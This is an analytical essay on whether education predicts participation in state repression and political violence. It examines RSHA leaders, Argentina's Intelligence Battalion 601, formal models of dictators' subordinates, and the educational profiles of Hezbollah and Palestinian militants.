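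Graduates did not avoid the RSHA. The office combined three kinds of staff who had reached their posts by different routes. Lawyers in the Gestapo had entered under the rules of the higher civil service. Detectives, in the Gestapo and the criminal police, had often come up through the ranks. Those rules did not apply to the staff of the SD, the intelligence service of the SS, because it was a party organisation and the Nazi Party paid their salaries. The Gestapo's lawyers should therefore be compared with lawyers in other state offices, the detectives with other detectives, and the SD's staff with people who worked for other parts of the party.

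The entry rules can explain the first group well, but not why the SD had so many graduates. The Holocaust Education & Archive Research Team reports that the leaders with degrees in subjects other than law mostly worked in the SD. A degree in German literature, for example, did not entitle anyone to a senior police post.

### How educated political leaders usually are

People who govern are usually highly educated, including those who have never been involved in an atrocity. In *Who Rules the World?*, Gerring, Oncel and colleagues (2019) collected data on 38,085 leaders in 145 countries between 2010 and 2013, including heads of government, cabinet ministers, members of parliament and senior judges. They scored education from 1 for primary school to 6 for a doctorate, with 4 for a university degree and 5 for a postgraduate one, and then averaged the scores within each country. The mean across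 countries was 4.3, and national averages ranged from 3.4 in Guinea-Bissau to 4.9 in Kazakhstan. Most leaders had a university or postgraduate degree, and only 2% had come from blue-collar jobs.

The leaders' subjects were also similar to those studied in the RSHA. Among leaders whose field of study was known, 21% had studied law, 22% economics or business and 12% another social science. These fields accounted for two thirds of those in the top one or two positions in each country. Few of the leaders had a doctorate, so the RSHA stands out in that respect, although German doctorates in the 1920s differed from doctorates today.

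These figures come from a period when degrees were much more common than in Weimar Germany, so they can't provide a denominator for the RSHA. But they show that a mostly graduate leadership needs no special explanation, since almost any cabinet is also made up mostly of graduates.

Dictatorships might be different, since they can appoint whom they like, but the evidence is mixed. Besley and Reynal-Querol, in *Do democracies select more educated leaders?*, studied more than 1,400 national leaders between 1848 and 2004 and found that democracies were around 20% more likely to select highly educated ones. Their method accounts for permanent differences between countries and for worldwide changes from year to year, so the result doesn't simply reflect the spread of both democracy and education over time. Gerring and colleagues found little difference between democracies and autocracies. The two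 results may not conflict, because the first covers national leaders over a century and a half and the second mostly covers members of parliament at a single point in time.

If Besley and Reynal-Querol are right that autocracies select less educated leaders than democracies do, comparing leaders who ordered mass killings with leaders who did not could also mislead. Autocracies probably commit more mass killings than democracies, so less educated leaders could be more common among those who ordered them simply because autocracies select such leaders. Education would then seem to restrain leaders when the political system was responsible.

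Researchers also disagree about whether educated leaders govern better. Some economists have linked educated leaders to faster growth, but the political scientists Nicholas Carnes and Noam Lupu found that leaders with a college education did not govern better than those without one. In Brazil, for example, they found that mayors with degrees were no less likely to be corrupt. Corruption is very different from mass murder, but these mayors all held the same office and had the same kinds of opportunity. The finding counts against the idea that graduates in power behave noticeably better than others, and suggests that a degree is a poor guide to skill at governing.

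A similar comparison for mass killing would test whether leaders who ordered it differed in education from those who did not. Nobody seems to have published one. The closest study, Kim's *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing* (2016), argues that leaders who came to power through revolution are more willing to commit mass killing than other leaders. It includes leaders who did and did not order mass killing, but it compares them by how they gained power and doesn't examine their education. Better-educated heads of state don't seem to start fewer international conflicts than others, though a leader may go to war without being willing to murder civilians. Any study of education would also have to separate its effect from that of revolutionary politics, because many of the RSHA's leaders were both educated and revolutionary.

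### Recruits who were already radicals

The RSHA needs more explanation than the bureaucratic account given so far, in which the state required degrees, graduates filled the posts, and some of the posts turned out to involve genocide.

The SD's preference for educated recruits attracted attention years before the war. In August 1936 the exile magazine *Die neue Weltbühne* described the service's informants as very intelligent, educated people who often spoke several languages, and contrasted them with the thugs of the Gestapo. *Elite im Verborgenen* (Schreiber, 2008), a study of the SD in Saxony, reports that some of the magazine's readers, themselves refugees, objected. One accepted that the SD might have the ablest people in the Nazi movement, but wrote that they were by no means too refined to torture a suspect. The readers then argued about whether education and violence were compatible,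 so the argument from educated perpetrators is older than the Holocaust.

Schreiber warns that the articles mixed facts with rumour and exaggeration, but the SD did have practical reasons to want educated people. It wanted to observe and influence important institutions from the inside, so it needed people who already worked in them. Its network of more than 2,700 people in Saxony included judges, doctors, company directors and a history professor. A spy service that reports on universities will employ academics even if they are no more willing to spy than other people.

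Heydrich and his deputy Werner Best, a lawyer with a doctorate who handled much of the Gestapo's staffing, also looked for young academics who were already committed to the Nazi cause. Best insisted on legal training for senior police officials, while Heydrich came to distrust lawyers, and the dispute contributed to Best's departure from the RSHA in 1940. Yad Vashem's review of Wildt accordingly calls the leaders a "selected elite".

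Many of the recruits had been radicals before it could help their careers. Many future RSHA leaders had been active in the National Socialist Student Association, and everyone who later listed membership before 1933 in his SS biography also listed the offices he had held there. These students demanded the dismissal of Jewish and left-wing professors and saw themselves as a future ruling elite. Others belonged to rival far-right groups. Arndt describes the Black Hand, a Leipzig student group that still opposed the Nazis in 1933. Some of its members later made careers in the RSHA.

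Hans Ehlich and Erwin Weinmann were respected doctors with families and substantial incomes who left their practices to join the SS. Neither entry rules nor a shortage of jobs can explain their decision. The job market probably did matter for other graduates, since even well-qualified people had poor prospects in the last years of the Weimar Republic. Arndt writes that the careers available after 1933 silenced the doubts of some who had found the Nazis vulgar.

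These men's early radicalism is limited evidence that they were willing to kill. According to the Holocaust Education & Archive Research Team, none of them had envisaged the systematic extermination of the Jews as students, and there is no sign of such plans when they joined the police or the SD. Their antisemitism at university did not distinguish them from most of the educated middle class. Wildt argues that their ideology became murderous in an institution that put no limits on it. As evidence, he points out that most of them returned to ordinary careers after 1945. On this view, a young man's convictions made him a likely recruit, but he became willing to do more as he worked there.

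### How much this says about education and willingness

The recruitment evidence counts against setting the willingness term in the odds formula to 1. Most of the RSHA's leaders had chosen a political career, and their superiors selected them partly for their politics, so they were not a random sample of civil servants.

But this is mainly evidence that *radical* graduates were more willing than other graduates, not that graduates were more willing than people without degrees. Imagine a town with 100 graduates and 1,000 other men, where 10% of each group are radicals. A police chief wants eight radical officers and prefers educated ones. He can fill all eight posts from the ten radical graduates. All his officers then have degrees and radical pasts, although education and radicalism are unrelated in the town. Heydrich and Best's preferences could have had the same effect on a larger scale.

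University might still have made some men more radical. The nationalist student groups gave them an ideology, contacts and practice in political organising, which a young man who went straight to work in a shop would have missed. If so, higher education increased willingness in Weimar Germany because of who was teaching and recruiting on campus, and the same degree might have had no such effect in another country or decade. Some of the men may also have been radicals before they enrolled, and a list of student activists who later joined the RSHA can't rule that out.

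The RSHA's leaders can be compared with one another, since about a third of the 221 had not been to university. *Generation of the Unbound* reports that it is hard to find any RSHA leader who did not serve in an Einsatzkommando, one of the detachments that carried out mass shootings in the occupied territories. If nearly all of them served, the men with and without a university education must have served at roughly the same rate. But they had all passed through the same selection, which may have evened out any earlier difference between the two groups, and service in the detachments was partly a matter of orders.

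Historians could use personnel files to better test whether convictions or career rules brought lawyers into the Gestapo. They could take everyone who passed the second state examination in a given year and compare the student politics of those who joined the Gestapo and those who joined the tax office. If former activists chose the Gestapo much more often than classmates with the same marks, the purely bureaucratic explanation would be wrong for lawyers too.

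Testing the effect of a degree requires comparing graduates and non-graduates who faced the same choice. For example, a historian could take police officers of the same rank and age who were ordered to join a killing unit, and count how many in each group tried to get out of it. A better study would start before the screening, with everyone who could have applied to the political police, and track who applied, whom the force accepted and what they did once inside. That requires a list of the candidates as well as the recruits.

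## Who joins a repressive unit when every candidate is known

A list like this exists for Intelligence Battalion 601, the secret police unit of the Argentine army. Between 1975 and 1983, mostly under the military junta that seized power in 1976, the battalion directed the surveillance, kidnapping and killing of thousands of people. Argentina's justice ministry published the names of its members in 2015. In *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, Scharpf and Gläßel matched those names with the career records of all 4,287 army officers from the academy classes of 1947 to 1975. Of these officers, 152 served in the battalion, a participation rate of 3.5%. Because the records cover every officer in those classes, the rate can be calculated without estimating the number of candidates.

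The two political scientists found that officers who had done badly at the academy were more likely to serve in the battalion than those who had done well.

### How officers came to the battalion

The battalion reported directly to the junta and the army command, and regular army units and the other intelligence services had to pass their information to it. One of its three departments handled counterespionage and another logistics. The third, Central Reunión, infiltrated organisations and abducted suspects, most of whom died in secret detention centres after torture.

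New members came from ordinary army posts. Officers could request postings every year, and the general staff decided. A former member told Scharpf and Gläßel that the battalion had no special entry requirements. Officers stayed almost three years on average, and many then returned to regular units.

The records don't show whether the officers who served in the battalion had asked to join it. This matters for the explanation because an officer could have joined out of ambition or been sent by the general staff.

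### Academy rank and the chance of serving

Scharpf and Gläßel converted each officer's place in his graduating class to a scale from 0 for the best cadet to 100 for the worst:

graduation rank = (place in class − 1) ÷ (class size − 1) × 100

A cadet who ranked 50th in a class of 148 scores 49 ÷ 147 × 100, or about 33. The scale allows comparisons between large and small classes, but it gives the best cadet of a weak year the same score as the best cadet of a strong one.

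They then used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome change with a person's characteristics. In their fullest model, each extra point of graduation rank adds 0.013 to the natural logarithm of the odds of serving in the battalion. From the top of the class to the bottom, that adds up to 1.3, which multiplies the odds by e^1.3, or about 3.7. The model adjusts for the officer's branch of the army, his age on entering the academy, the literacy rate in his home province, the length of his training and how much of it took place under earlier military governments. Without these adjustments the increase per point is 0.014, so they make almost no difference.

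For an average infantry officer, the model predicts a 2.5% chance of serving in the battalion if he came top of his class and a 9% chance if he came bottom. The second figure is 3.6 times the first, an increase of 260% (the paper mistakenly says 360%). The 95% confidence intervals are 2% to 4% at the top and 5% to 14% at the bottom, so the size of the difference is quite uncertain, but its direction is fairly clear.

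Rank still explains very little about who joined. Even at the bottom of the class, 91% of infantry officers never served in the battalion. Scharpf and Gläßel report a pseudo R² of 0.02 with graduation rank alone and 0.04 with all the other variables added. This measure of fit is 0 for a model that gives every officer the same probability and 1 for a model that predicts every case perfectly. Similarly, smoking greatly raises the risk of lung cancer, but most smokers never get the disease.

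The word "dominate" in the paper's title is therefore a bit strong. The coefficients of the simplest model imply that about 50 of the 152 members finished in the top half of their class. A writer with only the membership list could name those 50 men and conclude that doing well at the academy was no obstacle to joining the secret police. The full list of officers shows that roughly 2.4% of the top half joined, compared with roughly 4.8% of the bottom half.

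### Blocked careers

Scharpf and Gläßel attribute the result to career pressure. The Argentine army had an "up-or-out" system, in which officers repeatedly passed over for promotion had to retire. Class rank had a lasting effect on an officer's career. Cadets from the top of the class were much more likely to become generals, while most of those from the bottom never rose above the middle ranks. Weak graduates were also less likely to get into the advanced schools that prepared officers for senior posts, and had fewer skills to offer a civilian employer.

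Secret police work offered such an officer a chance to revive his career. The work was unpleasant, carried a stigma and could cause lasting psychological harm, so officers with good prospects had little reason to want it. An officer with poor prospects would face weaker competition there and could show the regime that he was loyal. Scharpf and Gläßel call this "detouring" in their later work.

They tested several parts of this account:

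- Members of the battalion stayed in the army 16 months longer, on average, than other officers of similar rank from the same classes, and retired at higher ranks. The gains in rank were largest for the weakest graduates.
- Among new members, the weaker graduates were more likely to start in Central Reunión, the department that did the kidnapping.
- Inside the battalion, academy rank did not significantly predict promotion, although it mattered a great deal in the rest of the army.

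All of this fits the theory, but some of it could have other explanations. An officer who stayed in the army until 1983 had more years in which to join the battalion than one who left in 1977, so long service may be partly a cause of membership rather than a reward for it. Matching officers by class and rank doesn't remove this problem. The abler recruits may have gone to counterespionage because it needed their skills. With only 152 members, a real effect of academy rank on promotion could easily be statistically insignificant.

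A simpler explanation doesn't depend on the weak graduates being ambitious. Regular commanders may have kept their best officers and given up the ones they could spare, so that the general staff sent mostly weak graduates to the battalion. Records of the officers' stated preferences would help separate the two explanations. They would support career pressure if weak graduates asked for the battalion more often than strong ones did, but not if both asked equally often and the staff sent the weak ones.

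Either way, the result doesn't show that able officers had better values. A strong graduate may have avoided the repressive unit because he thought torture was wrong, or because he expected to command a regiment.

### Rulers who prefer weaker subordinates

*Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) offers one possible explanation for why a dictator would accept weak officers in a unit that his survival may depend on. In its model, a competent vizier (a ruler's chief minister) is dangerous because he can tell which plots against the ruler are likely to succeed.

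Suppose, to take an invented example, that one plot in four would succeed if the vizier joined it. Joining a successful plot is worth 8 to him, and joining a failed one is worth −8. A vizier who can't tell which plots will succeed would get 8 × ¼ − 8 × ¾ = −4 on average from joining, so he stays loyal. A vizier who can tell joins only the plots that will succeed and gains 8 each time. The ruler can't deter him by threatening punishment, because a ruler who has lost power can't punish anyone. So an insecure ruler may prefer a mediocre vizier, even though the mediocre one does the rest of the job worse.

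Gehlbach, who is working on a related theory of autocracy, describes this as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence. A co-author later called it a "toy model" in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), meaning that it shows roughly how things work but can't be used for precise forecasts.

Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, also uses a formal model to ask why dictators sometimes prefer incompetent subordinates. As Scharpf and Gläßel describe his argument, skilled officials expect any new regime to need them, so they have less reason to defend the present one. Scharpf and Gläßel also cite McMahon and Slantchev, who argue instead that a ruler should always hire skilled guardians and limit the resources they control.

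The Argentine data don't settle this dispute. The vizier model is about a ruler's closest advisers, but the battalion took mostly junior officers, and a first lieutenant has little opportunity to choose between rival plotters. Zakharov's argument applies to him more easily, since an officer with good prospects elsewhere has less to lose if the regime falls. But the data contain no direct evidence of why the general staff accepted the officers it did. Scharpf and Gläßel add to these theories a reason why weak officers would *want* the job, which the ruler can then exploit.

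### The book and its German cases

Scharpf and Gläßel extended the argument in *Making a Career in Dictatorship* (Oxford University Press, February 2026). The University of Copenhagen's *Banal but brutal* (2026) puts the Argentine dataset at 15,000 officers. In *The Secret Police Playbook*, their summary of the book, Scharpf and Gläßel mention "more than 4,000 officers" from the dictatorship. The larger number probably covers all the army records, which go back to the nineteenth century.

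The book adds a second way out of a blocked career, "forcing", in which an officer joins a coup and hopes that the next government will promote him. Strong performers may do this too if the regime starts to promote their more violent colleagues over them. Career pressure can therefore lead an officer to torture for the regime or to rebel against it, depending on what the regime offers him.

The book also has chapters on Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and Gambia. The Soviet case is the closest to Argentina. According to The New York Times' *Actually, Democracy Dies in H.R* (2026), the book says that the NKVD, Stalin's secret police, deliberately recruited people with poor skills, many with only a primary school education.

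For Germany, Scharpf and Gläßel rely on the biographies of individual men, including the opera singer Waldemar Klingelhöfer. DW's *Hitler's henchmen killed for promotions and recognition* (2026) reports that he left the state theatre in Kassel in 1935 to run the cultural department of the SD. In 1941 he joined Einsatzgruppe B, one of the mobile killing units, at first as a translator by his own account. He rose to command a detachment called Vorkommando Moscow, ordered many executions and carried out some of them himself. Gläßel attributes Klingelhöfer's conduct to "plain career pressure".

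Ernst Biberstein was a Protestant pastor who spied for the SD while working in the Nazi ministry for church affairs. After the ministry became dissatisfied with him, he moved to the SD and the SS. In 1942 he took command of Einsatzkommando 6 in Kyiv, where he ordered the murder of thousands of people.

Biberstein's story fits the theory better than Klingelhöfer's. His employer was unhappy with him, and he found a new career in the killing units. Klingelhöfer had a comfortable office job, and the outline of his life doesn't clearly show that his career had stalled. Both men also had political convictions long before the war. Biberstein was one of the first pastors to join the Nazi Party. Klingelhöfer had joined an antisemitic association in 1920 and published a book about the supposed influence of Jews and Freemasons in Russia. Heydrich and Himmler, the head of the SS, personally selected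 both men.

There is better evidence that Nazi leaders *used* career pressure. Himmler favoured thinning out the ranks from time to time so that the remaining men would work harder, and Heydrich described service in the killing units as a chance to prove oneself and earn a distinction. Many of the commanders had something to make up for, such as a disciplinary record, doubts about their "racial purity" or a lack of police experience. But this doesn't show how many other SS officers were in the same position and never joined a killing unit.

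Nobody has a German dataset comparable to the Argentine one, so this question has no answer yet. In a short review of the book, Matthews admires the Argentine data but for this reason is less persuaded that the findings carry over to the other countries.

The theory has also become harder to test as it has grown. In *Career Pressures and Organizational Evil*, Scharpf and Gläßel (2022) list six sources of career pressure and illustrate them all with examples from the units that carried out the Holocaust: incompetence, misconduct, origin, isolation, a backlog of people waiting for promotion, and a shrinking organisation. Most people who have worked in a large organisation could find at least one of these in their own careers. If nearly every SS officer was under some kind of pressure, pressure can't explain why some of them joined the killing units and others didn't. In Argentina, by contrast,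 the theory made a prediction about one measured variable, and the data could have contradicted it.

### Other units and other measures

The blogger macdonnchada, in *Are You Mediocre?*, objects that Battalion 601 was only one part of the repression. The navy, the air force, the police and the state intelligence service also took part. Plantet (2026), in *La mécanique d'une répression d'État*, calls the navy's mechanics school in Buenos Aires one of the dictatorship's main centres of detention, torture and killing. Smithsonian Magazine reports that naval officers there picked about a dozen prisoners every Wednesday for "transfer", a pretext for murdering them.

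The comparison between army officers is correct whatever the navy did, but the objection does affect what it means, because the study counts every officer outside the battalion as a non-member, including any who tortured or killed people in other army units. Among infantry officers, 2.5% of those from the top of their classes and 9% of those from the bottom joined the battalion. If another 20% of each group took part in the repression elsewhere, the participation rates would be 22.5% and 29%, and the bottom group would be only 1.3 times as likely to take part, not 3.6 times. The 20% is invented, and the true figure could differ between the groups.

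Scharpf and Gläßel go beyond their data when they write that the well-placed colleagues of these officers "remain silent bystanders". macdonnchada argues that the armed forces saw the destruction of subversion as their main task, not a side job for the less able, and that repression on this scale needed competent organisers. macdonnchada was responding to newspaper coverage, not to the study itself, but it is a fair criticism of that sentence.

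The study also covers only graduates of the officer academy. Even the weakest of them were well educated compared with Argentine men in general, and may also have been more able. The study therefore compares people within an educated group, and can't show whether educated people were more or less likely than others to join the secret police.

Academy rank is also an imperfect measure of intelligence. Academic work and military leadership made up about 80% of the final grade, and athletics and discipline made up the rest, so a clever cadet who was lazy or insubordinate would have ranked low. The discipline mark is a particular problem because a cadet with a violent temper might lose marks for it and later be more willing to hurt people. Part of the link between rank and membership could therefore reflect conduct rather than ability. The data show only that the dictatorship's intelligence officers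 tended to have lower marks than other officers, although the study began after an Argentine official told Scharpf that they had been "essentially idiots".

This study is still better evidence on the no-correlation claim than any list of names. It points to a modest negative relationship between academy performance and service in one repressive unit of one army. If the same relationship held between ability and atrocities in general, the no-correlation claim would be false, but the study can't establish that it does.

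### Underachievers in the ranks, doctorates at the top

Nearly a third of the RSHA's leaders had doctorates, which at first seems hard to reconcile with a secret police full of underachievers. Reconstructing Judaism's *The Gestapo, the Storm Troopers and ICE* notes that many of the most murderous Gestapo officers also had doctorates.

A man can be educated by the standards of the whole population and still be an underachiever among his colleagues. Suppose a police force staffs a new unit with 20 lawyers to run it and 180 constables to serve under them, and that 15 of the lawyers and 120 of the constables ranked in the lower half of their training classes. Every leader of the unit has a law degree, yet 135 of its 200 members, about two thirds, are underachievers.

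Division of labour widens the gap. Scharpf and Gläßel cite the historian George Browder's finding that the Nazi secret police tended to give its well-educated members administrative work and leave hands-on violence to men with poor records. The leaders' names are on the orders, so a historian who starts from the documents will mostly find educated men.

Something similar probably happened in Argentina. Colonels commanded Battalion 601 and lieutenant colonels ran its departments, but most of its members were junior, and the main result is the same when Scharpf and Gläßel leave out the middle ranks. We can therefore learn little from the study about the people in charge. The generals who ran the country had risen through a system that favoured the best cadets. That system would explain why strong graduates were probably overrepresented among those who ordered the repression, and also why they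 were underrepresented in the unit that carried out much of it.

Well-educated people can face career pressure too. In University Post's *What do PhD students and ICE agents have in common?*, Scharpf cites graduates in the crowded Weimar job market as an example. A young man with a doctorate might have had no better prospects than a cadet at the bottom of his class. Rivalry between agencies may also have mattered. Scharpf and Gläßel expect security chiefs to care more about competence when they are trying to outdo a rival service, as the chiefs of the SD and the Gestapo often were.

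None of this shows that the RSHA's lawyers were underachievers by the standards of their profession. Historians could test this by comparing the examination marks, as well as the student politics, of the Gestapo's lawyers and their former classmates. If the Gestapo's lawyers had the better marks, weak performance could not have driven them there, and the theory would have to rely on the shortage of jobs or one of the other pressures.

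## Volunteering and screening in violent movements

The Argentine general staff could send an officer to Battalion 601 whether or not he wanted to go. An underground movement usually has to wait for volunteers, and its leaders then choose which of them to use. In several such movements, the members were better educated than the surrounding population. This could mean that educated people were keener to join, or only that the leaders preferred them.

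### Hezbollah fighters and Palestinian militants

Hezbollah is a Shiite movement that formed in 1982 to fight the Israeli occupation of southern Lebanon. *Education, Poverty and Terrorism* (Krueger and Malečková, 2003) compared 129 members of its military wing who died between 1982 and 1994 with 120,796 Lebanese people aged 15 to 38. Details of the dead came from articles in Hezbollah's weekly newspaper, and the comparison group came from a 1996 housing survey. Most of the dead were guerrillas rather than terrorists in a narrow sense. Attacks on military posts were the most common cause of death, and only three died in suicide bombings.

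The articles gave the schooling of 78 of them:

| Highest level attended | Hezbollah dead | Lebanese aged 15–38 |
|---|---|---|
| Illiterate | 0% | 6% |
| Can read and write | 22% | 7% |
| Primary | 17% | 23% |
| Preparatory | 14% | 26% |
| Secondary | 33% | 23% |
| University or higher | 14% | 15% |

The fighters were more likely than the population to have reached at least secondary school (47%, against 38%). But they were no more likely to have been to university, and they were three times as likely to be at the level just above illiteracy. They were also younger, with an average age of 22 against 26, and Krueger and Malečková expect the gap in schooling would be wider between people of the same age.

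After adjusting for age and poverty, they found that people with secondary schooling had about 1.3 times the odds of being among the dead fighters. Only about three in 10,000 people of that age belonged to the military wing, so the odds ratio is practically a ratio of participation rates. Much of the difference depends on where the fighters lived. Beirut was home to 42% of them but only 13% of the population, and its residents are better educated than other Lebanese. Adjusting for region as well lowers the ratio to about 1.2, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from 1. In Beirut and the heavily Shiite districts alone, the ratio is about 1.3 again, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

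Hezbollah also provided some of the schooling, since 21% of the dead had studied in its education system. Those men's schooling partly reflects early contact with the movement.

The economist Claude Berrebi found a far larger gap among Palestinians. He collected biographies of 285 dead militants, mostly from the magazines of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, covering 1987 to 2002. Of the 208 whose education he could establish, 96% had finished high school and 65% had some higher education, according to JNS (2016), a news service that interviewed him. Among Palestinians of the same age, sex and religion, the figures were 51% and 15%. The militants were also about half as likely to be poor (16%, against 31%).

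Missing information can't explain this gap, because even if none of the other 77 men had any higher education, the share would be 135 out of 285, or 47%, more than three times the population's. If the 65% is accurate, the odds of higher education were 65 to 35 among the militants and 15 to 85 in the population, so men with higher education were about ten times as likely as other men to appear in Berrebi's data. The published version of his study, *Evidence about the Link Between Education, Poverty and Terrorism among Palestinians*, reports that education and a higher standard of living were associated with joining Hamas or Islamic Jihad and with becoming a suicide bomber.

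Krueger and Malečková also list 27 members of the Jewish Underground, which attacked Palestinians in the early 1980s. The list includes teachers, engineers, a chemist and a combat pilot. They didn't systematically compare these men with other Israelis, so the list supports little beyond the existence claim. They excluded state terrorism from their study because they suspected that people come to it by a different process, so their findings don't automatically apply to the RSHA.

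### Who volunteers and whom the leaders accept

Bueno De Mesquita (2005), in *The Quality of Terror*, built a formal model in which the best-educated people are the least likely to volunteer, yet the people who carry out attacks are not short of education. In outline, it works like this:

1. Each potential recruit weighs what joining is worth to him against what he would give up.
2. People with more ability or education usually have better jobs, so they have more to give up.
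3. Volunteers therefore come mostly from people with little ability or education.
4. The organisation screens the volunteers and takes the best, because capable people are better at carrying out attacks.
5. Outsiders see the people whom the organisation used, not the ones it turned away.

In a hypothetical example, a territory has 2,000 graduates and 8,000 other men. A graduate's job is worth 10 to him and another man's job is worth 4. In both groups, 1% of the men value joining at 12, another 3% value it at 6, and the rest don't value it at all. A man volunteers if joining is worth more to him than his job, so 1% of the graduates and 4% of the others volunteer. The organisation needs 25 people and takes graduates first.

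| | Graduates | Other men | Graduate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 2,000 | 8,000 | 20% |
| Volunteers | 20 | 320 | 6% |
| Operatives | 20 | 5 | 80% |

Graduates are a quarter as likely as other men to volunteer but 16 times as likely to become operatives. A researcher who compared the 25 operatives with the population would find a result like Berrebi's and might conclude that education makes men keener to join, even though graduates volunteered less often.

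The example works only if a few graduates are committed enough to give up good jobs, because screening cannot select graduates if none volunteer. There must also be more volunteers than places, since the members of an organisation that accepts everyone will resemble its volunteers.

Both groups in the example are equally committed to the cause, and graduates volunteer less often only because they have better jobs. Even a complete list of volunteers would therefore reflect people's job prospects as well as their values.

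If a recession cuts the value of a graduate's job from 10 to 5, the graduates who value joining at 6 also volunteer. There are now 80 graduate volunteers, and the organisation can fill all 25 places with graduates even though nobody has become more radical. Bueno De Mesquita offers the model as a way to reconcile two findings that seem to conflict: terrorists are not poor or uneducated, and terrorism is more common when the economy is weak.

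The second of those findings is disputed. Krueger and Malečková compared 148 countries and found that, after accounting for civil liberties, poorer countries did not produce more international terrorists. They also point out that unemployment in the West Bank and Gaza fell from 26% in mid-1998 to 17% in spring 2000, a few months before the second Palestinian uprising began. The first uprising fits the model better. It began in December 1987, during a period when the real daily wages of Palestinian college graduates fell by around 30% while those of high school graduates held steady.

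In the model, government crackdowns can raise or lower recruitment. If the police arrest the bomb-makers, joining achieves less, so fewer people want to do it. But a crackdown can also anger people who had been indifferent, and it can damage the economy, which leaves potential recruits with less to lose.

### Evidence of screening

Nasra Hassan, a United Nations relief worker, interviewed nearly 250 Palestinian militants and their associates between 1996 and 1999. As Krueger and Malečková report, a Hamas leader complained to her about the "hordes of young men who beat on our doors" asking for suicide missions. The groups generally rejected anyone who was under 18, was married with family responsibilities or was a family's only earner. A militant leader has an obvious reason to exaggerate the number of volunteers, but the detailed rules for rejecting people are harder to explain without a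 surplus of them.

Those rules affect how to read Berrebi's finding that married men were much less likely to take part. Marriage may make men more cautious, but at least for suicide missions, leaders were also turning married men away. Berrebi's data can't be used to separate men's own choices from leaders' screening, for either marriage or education. No rule about schooling appears in Hassan's interviews, but Krueger and Malečková think leaders probably saw education as a sign of commitment and of the ability to prepare for and carry out a mission.

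Benmelech and Berrebi tested whether educated bombers were more useful. They matched the education and age of Palestinian suicide bombers to the targets and outcomes of their attacks. The organisations gave more important targets to older and better-educated bombers, who also killed more people and were less likely to fail. Some of the extra deaths are probably due to the targets, since an attack on a crowded city centre tends to kill more people whoever carries it out. But the way the organisations assigned targets suggests that they paid attention to education.

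In a later study, *Economic Conditions and the Quality of Suicide Terrorism*, Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor examined whether economic conditions were related to who carried out attacks. Earlier research had found no link between economic conditions and the number of attacks, but they found that when unemployment was high, the bombers were better educated and attacked more important targets. The same happens in the invented territory, where the recession changes who the operatives are but not how many there are.

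Neither study included the men whom the groups rejected, so both results are also compatible with educated men volunteering in large numbers. The best evidence on volunteers comes from Islamic State personnel records, which distinguish recruits who volunteered for suicide attacks from those who were to serve as ordinary fighters. Morris (2020) compared the two in *Who Wants to Be a Suicide Bomber?* and found that the volunteers tended to have less education and less religious knowledge. If suicide bombers are often well educated, this is probably because leaders pick them, not because educated recruits volunteer.

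That is strong evidence against the main alternative to screening, so it supports screening only indirectly. Everyone in the comparison had also already joined the Islamic State, so it doesn't measure whether educated people were more or less likely to join. And a man who asked to be a fighter instead of a bomber still expected to kill people, and may simply have wanted to live.

It is also unclear how much choice the leaders had. *Choosing to Fight, Choosing to Die* examines how the Islamic State's foreign recruits became suicide bombers or frontline fighters. About 11% of them volunteered for a suicide role, compared with 56% of the foreigners who joined the group's predecessor in Iraq in 2006 and 2007. Leaders with fewer volunteers can't be as selective unless they also plan fewer missions.

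### Educated people are more politically active

A violent movement can end up with educated operatives without screening for them, even if educated people in the population are less inclined to violence. *Who Becomes a Terrorist?*, Alexander Lee's study of Bengal under British rule, cites lack of information and opportunity cost to explain why the terrorists there were better educated than the public but less educated than nonviolent activists. A labourer who can't read the newspapers and knows nobody in politics is unlikely to find his way into a secret society, however angry he is. A successful lawyer can easily enter politics, but he would lose his practice if he threw a bomb.

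Suppose that 10% of educated men and 1% of other men become politically active, and that 5% of the educated activists and 10% of the other activists become terrorists. Then 0.5% of educated men become terrorists, compared with 0.1% of other men. Education multiplies the overall risk by five, although it halves the risk among activists.

Lee and Bueno De Mesquita therefore agree that good prospects discourage people from violence, but they disagree about what happens to people with little education. In Bueno De Mesquita's model they volunteer and the organisation rejects them, whereas in Lee's theory many never get close enough to volunteer. A list of rejected applicants would help decide between the two, since it should contain many more uneducated men if Bueno De Mesquita is right than if Lee is. The answer probably differs between movements. Hamas was a mass organisation that ran charities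 and mosques in poor neighbourhoods, so a labourer in Gaza would have had much less trouble finding it than a labourer in Bengal had finding a secret society.

Lee's data come from police files, which may exaggerate the difference. The police had reason to record anyone who planted a bomb, but among peaceful activists they probably took more interest in the prominent ones, who tended to be lawyers and other professionals. Still, the terrorists were also less wealthy than the other activists, which fits the theory. Lee limits the conclusion to recruitment within elites, where higher status seems to make terrorism less likely. Similarly, among the Argentine officers, the weaker graduates of an elite academy were more likely to join the secret police.

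Opinion polls avoid both filters, because a respondent doesn't need contacts in a movement or the approval of its leaders. Krueger and Malečková used a poll of 1,357 Palestinian adults taken in December 2001, during the second uprising. Support for armed attacks against Israeli targets was 72% among illiterate people and 86% among those with secondary schooling. Respondents with more than secondary schooling favoured the attacks by a margin of 68 percentage points, compared with 46 points among illiterate people.

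Another question in the poll asked whether any circumstances could justify using terrorism for political goals. Among people who gave an opinion, 42% of illiterate respondents and 43% of those with secondary schooling said yes. Among all respondents, support again looked higher among the educated, at 39% compared with 32%, but 22% of the illiterate respondents had no opinion, compared with 9% of those with secondary schooling. On this question, the more educated respondents seem to have been more likely to hold a view, but not to hold a more violent one, as one would expect if education mainly makes people more political. In their earlier working paper, *Education, Poverty, Political Violence and Terrorism*, Krueger and Maleckova (2002) make a similar comparison with voting, which is also more common among people with more education and income.

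That doesn't explain the answers about armed attacks, where nearly everyone had an opinion and the gap remained. Illiterate Palestinians were probably older than the rest and more often women, so the gap may reflect age or sex rather than schooling. Telling an interviewer that you support an attack is also very different from taking part in one. But the poll shows no sign that education makes people less willing to endorse political violence, and there should be some sign if education reliably had that effect.

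### Movements where education still predicts joining

Lee's argument could explain Berrebi's figures only if about two thirds of comparable nonviolent Palestinian activists had also been to college. That may be true, particularly if many of them were students. But Berrebi compared the militants with the general population, so his data can't show whether education still predicted joining the militants among activists.

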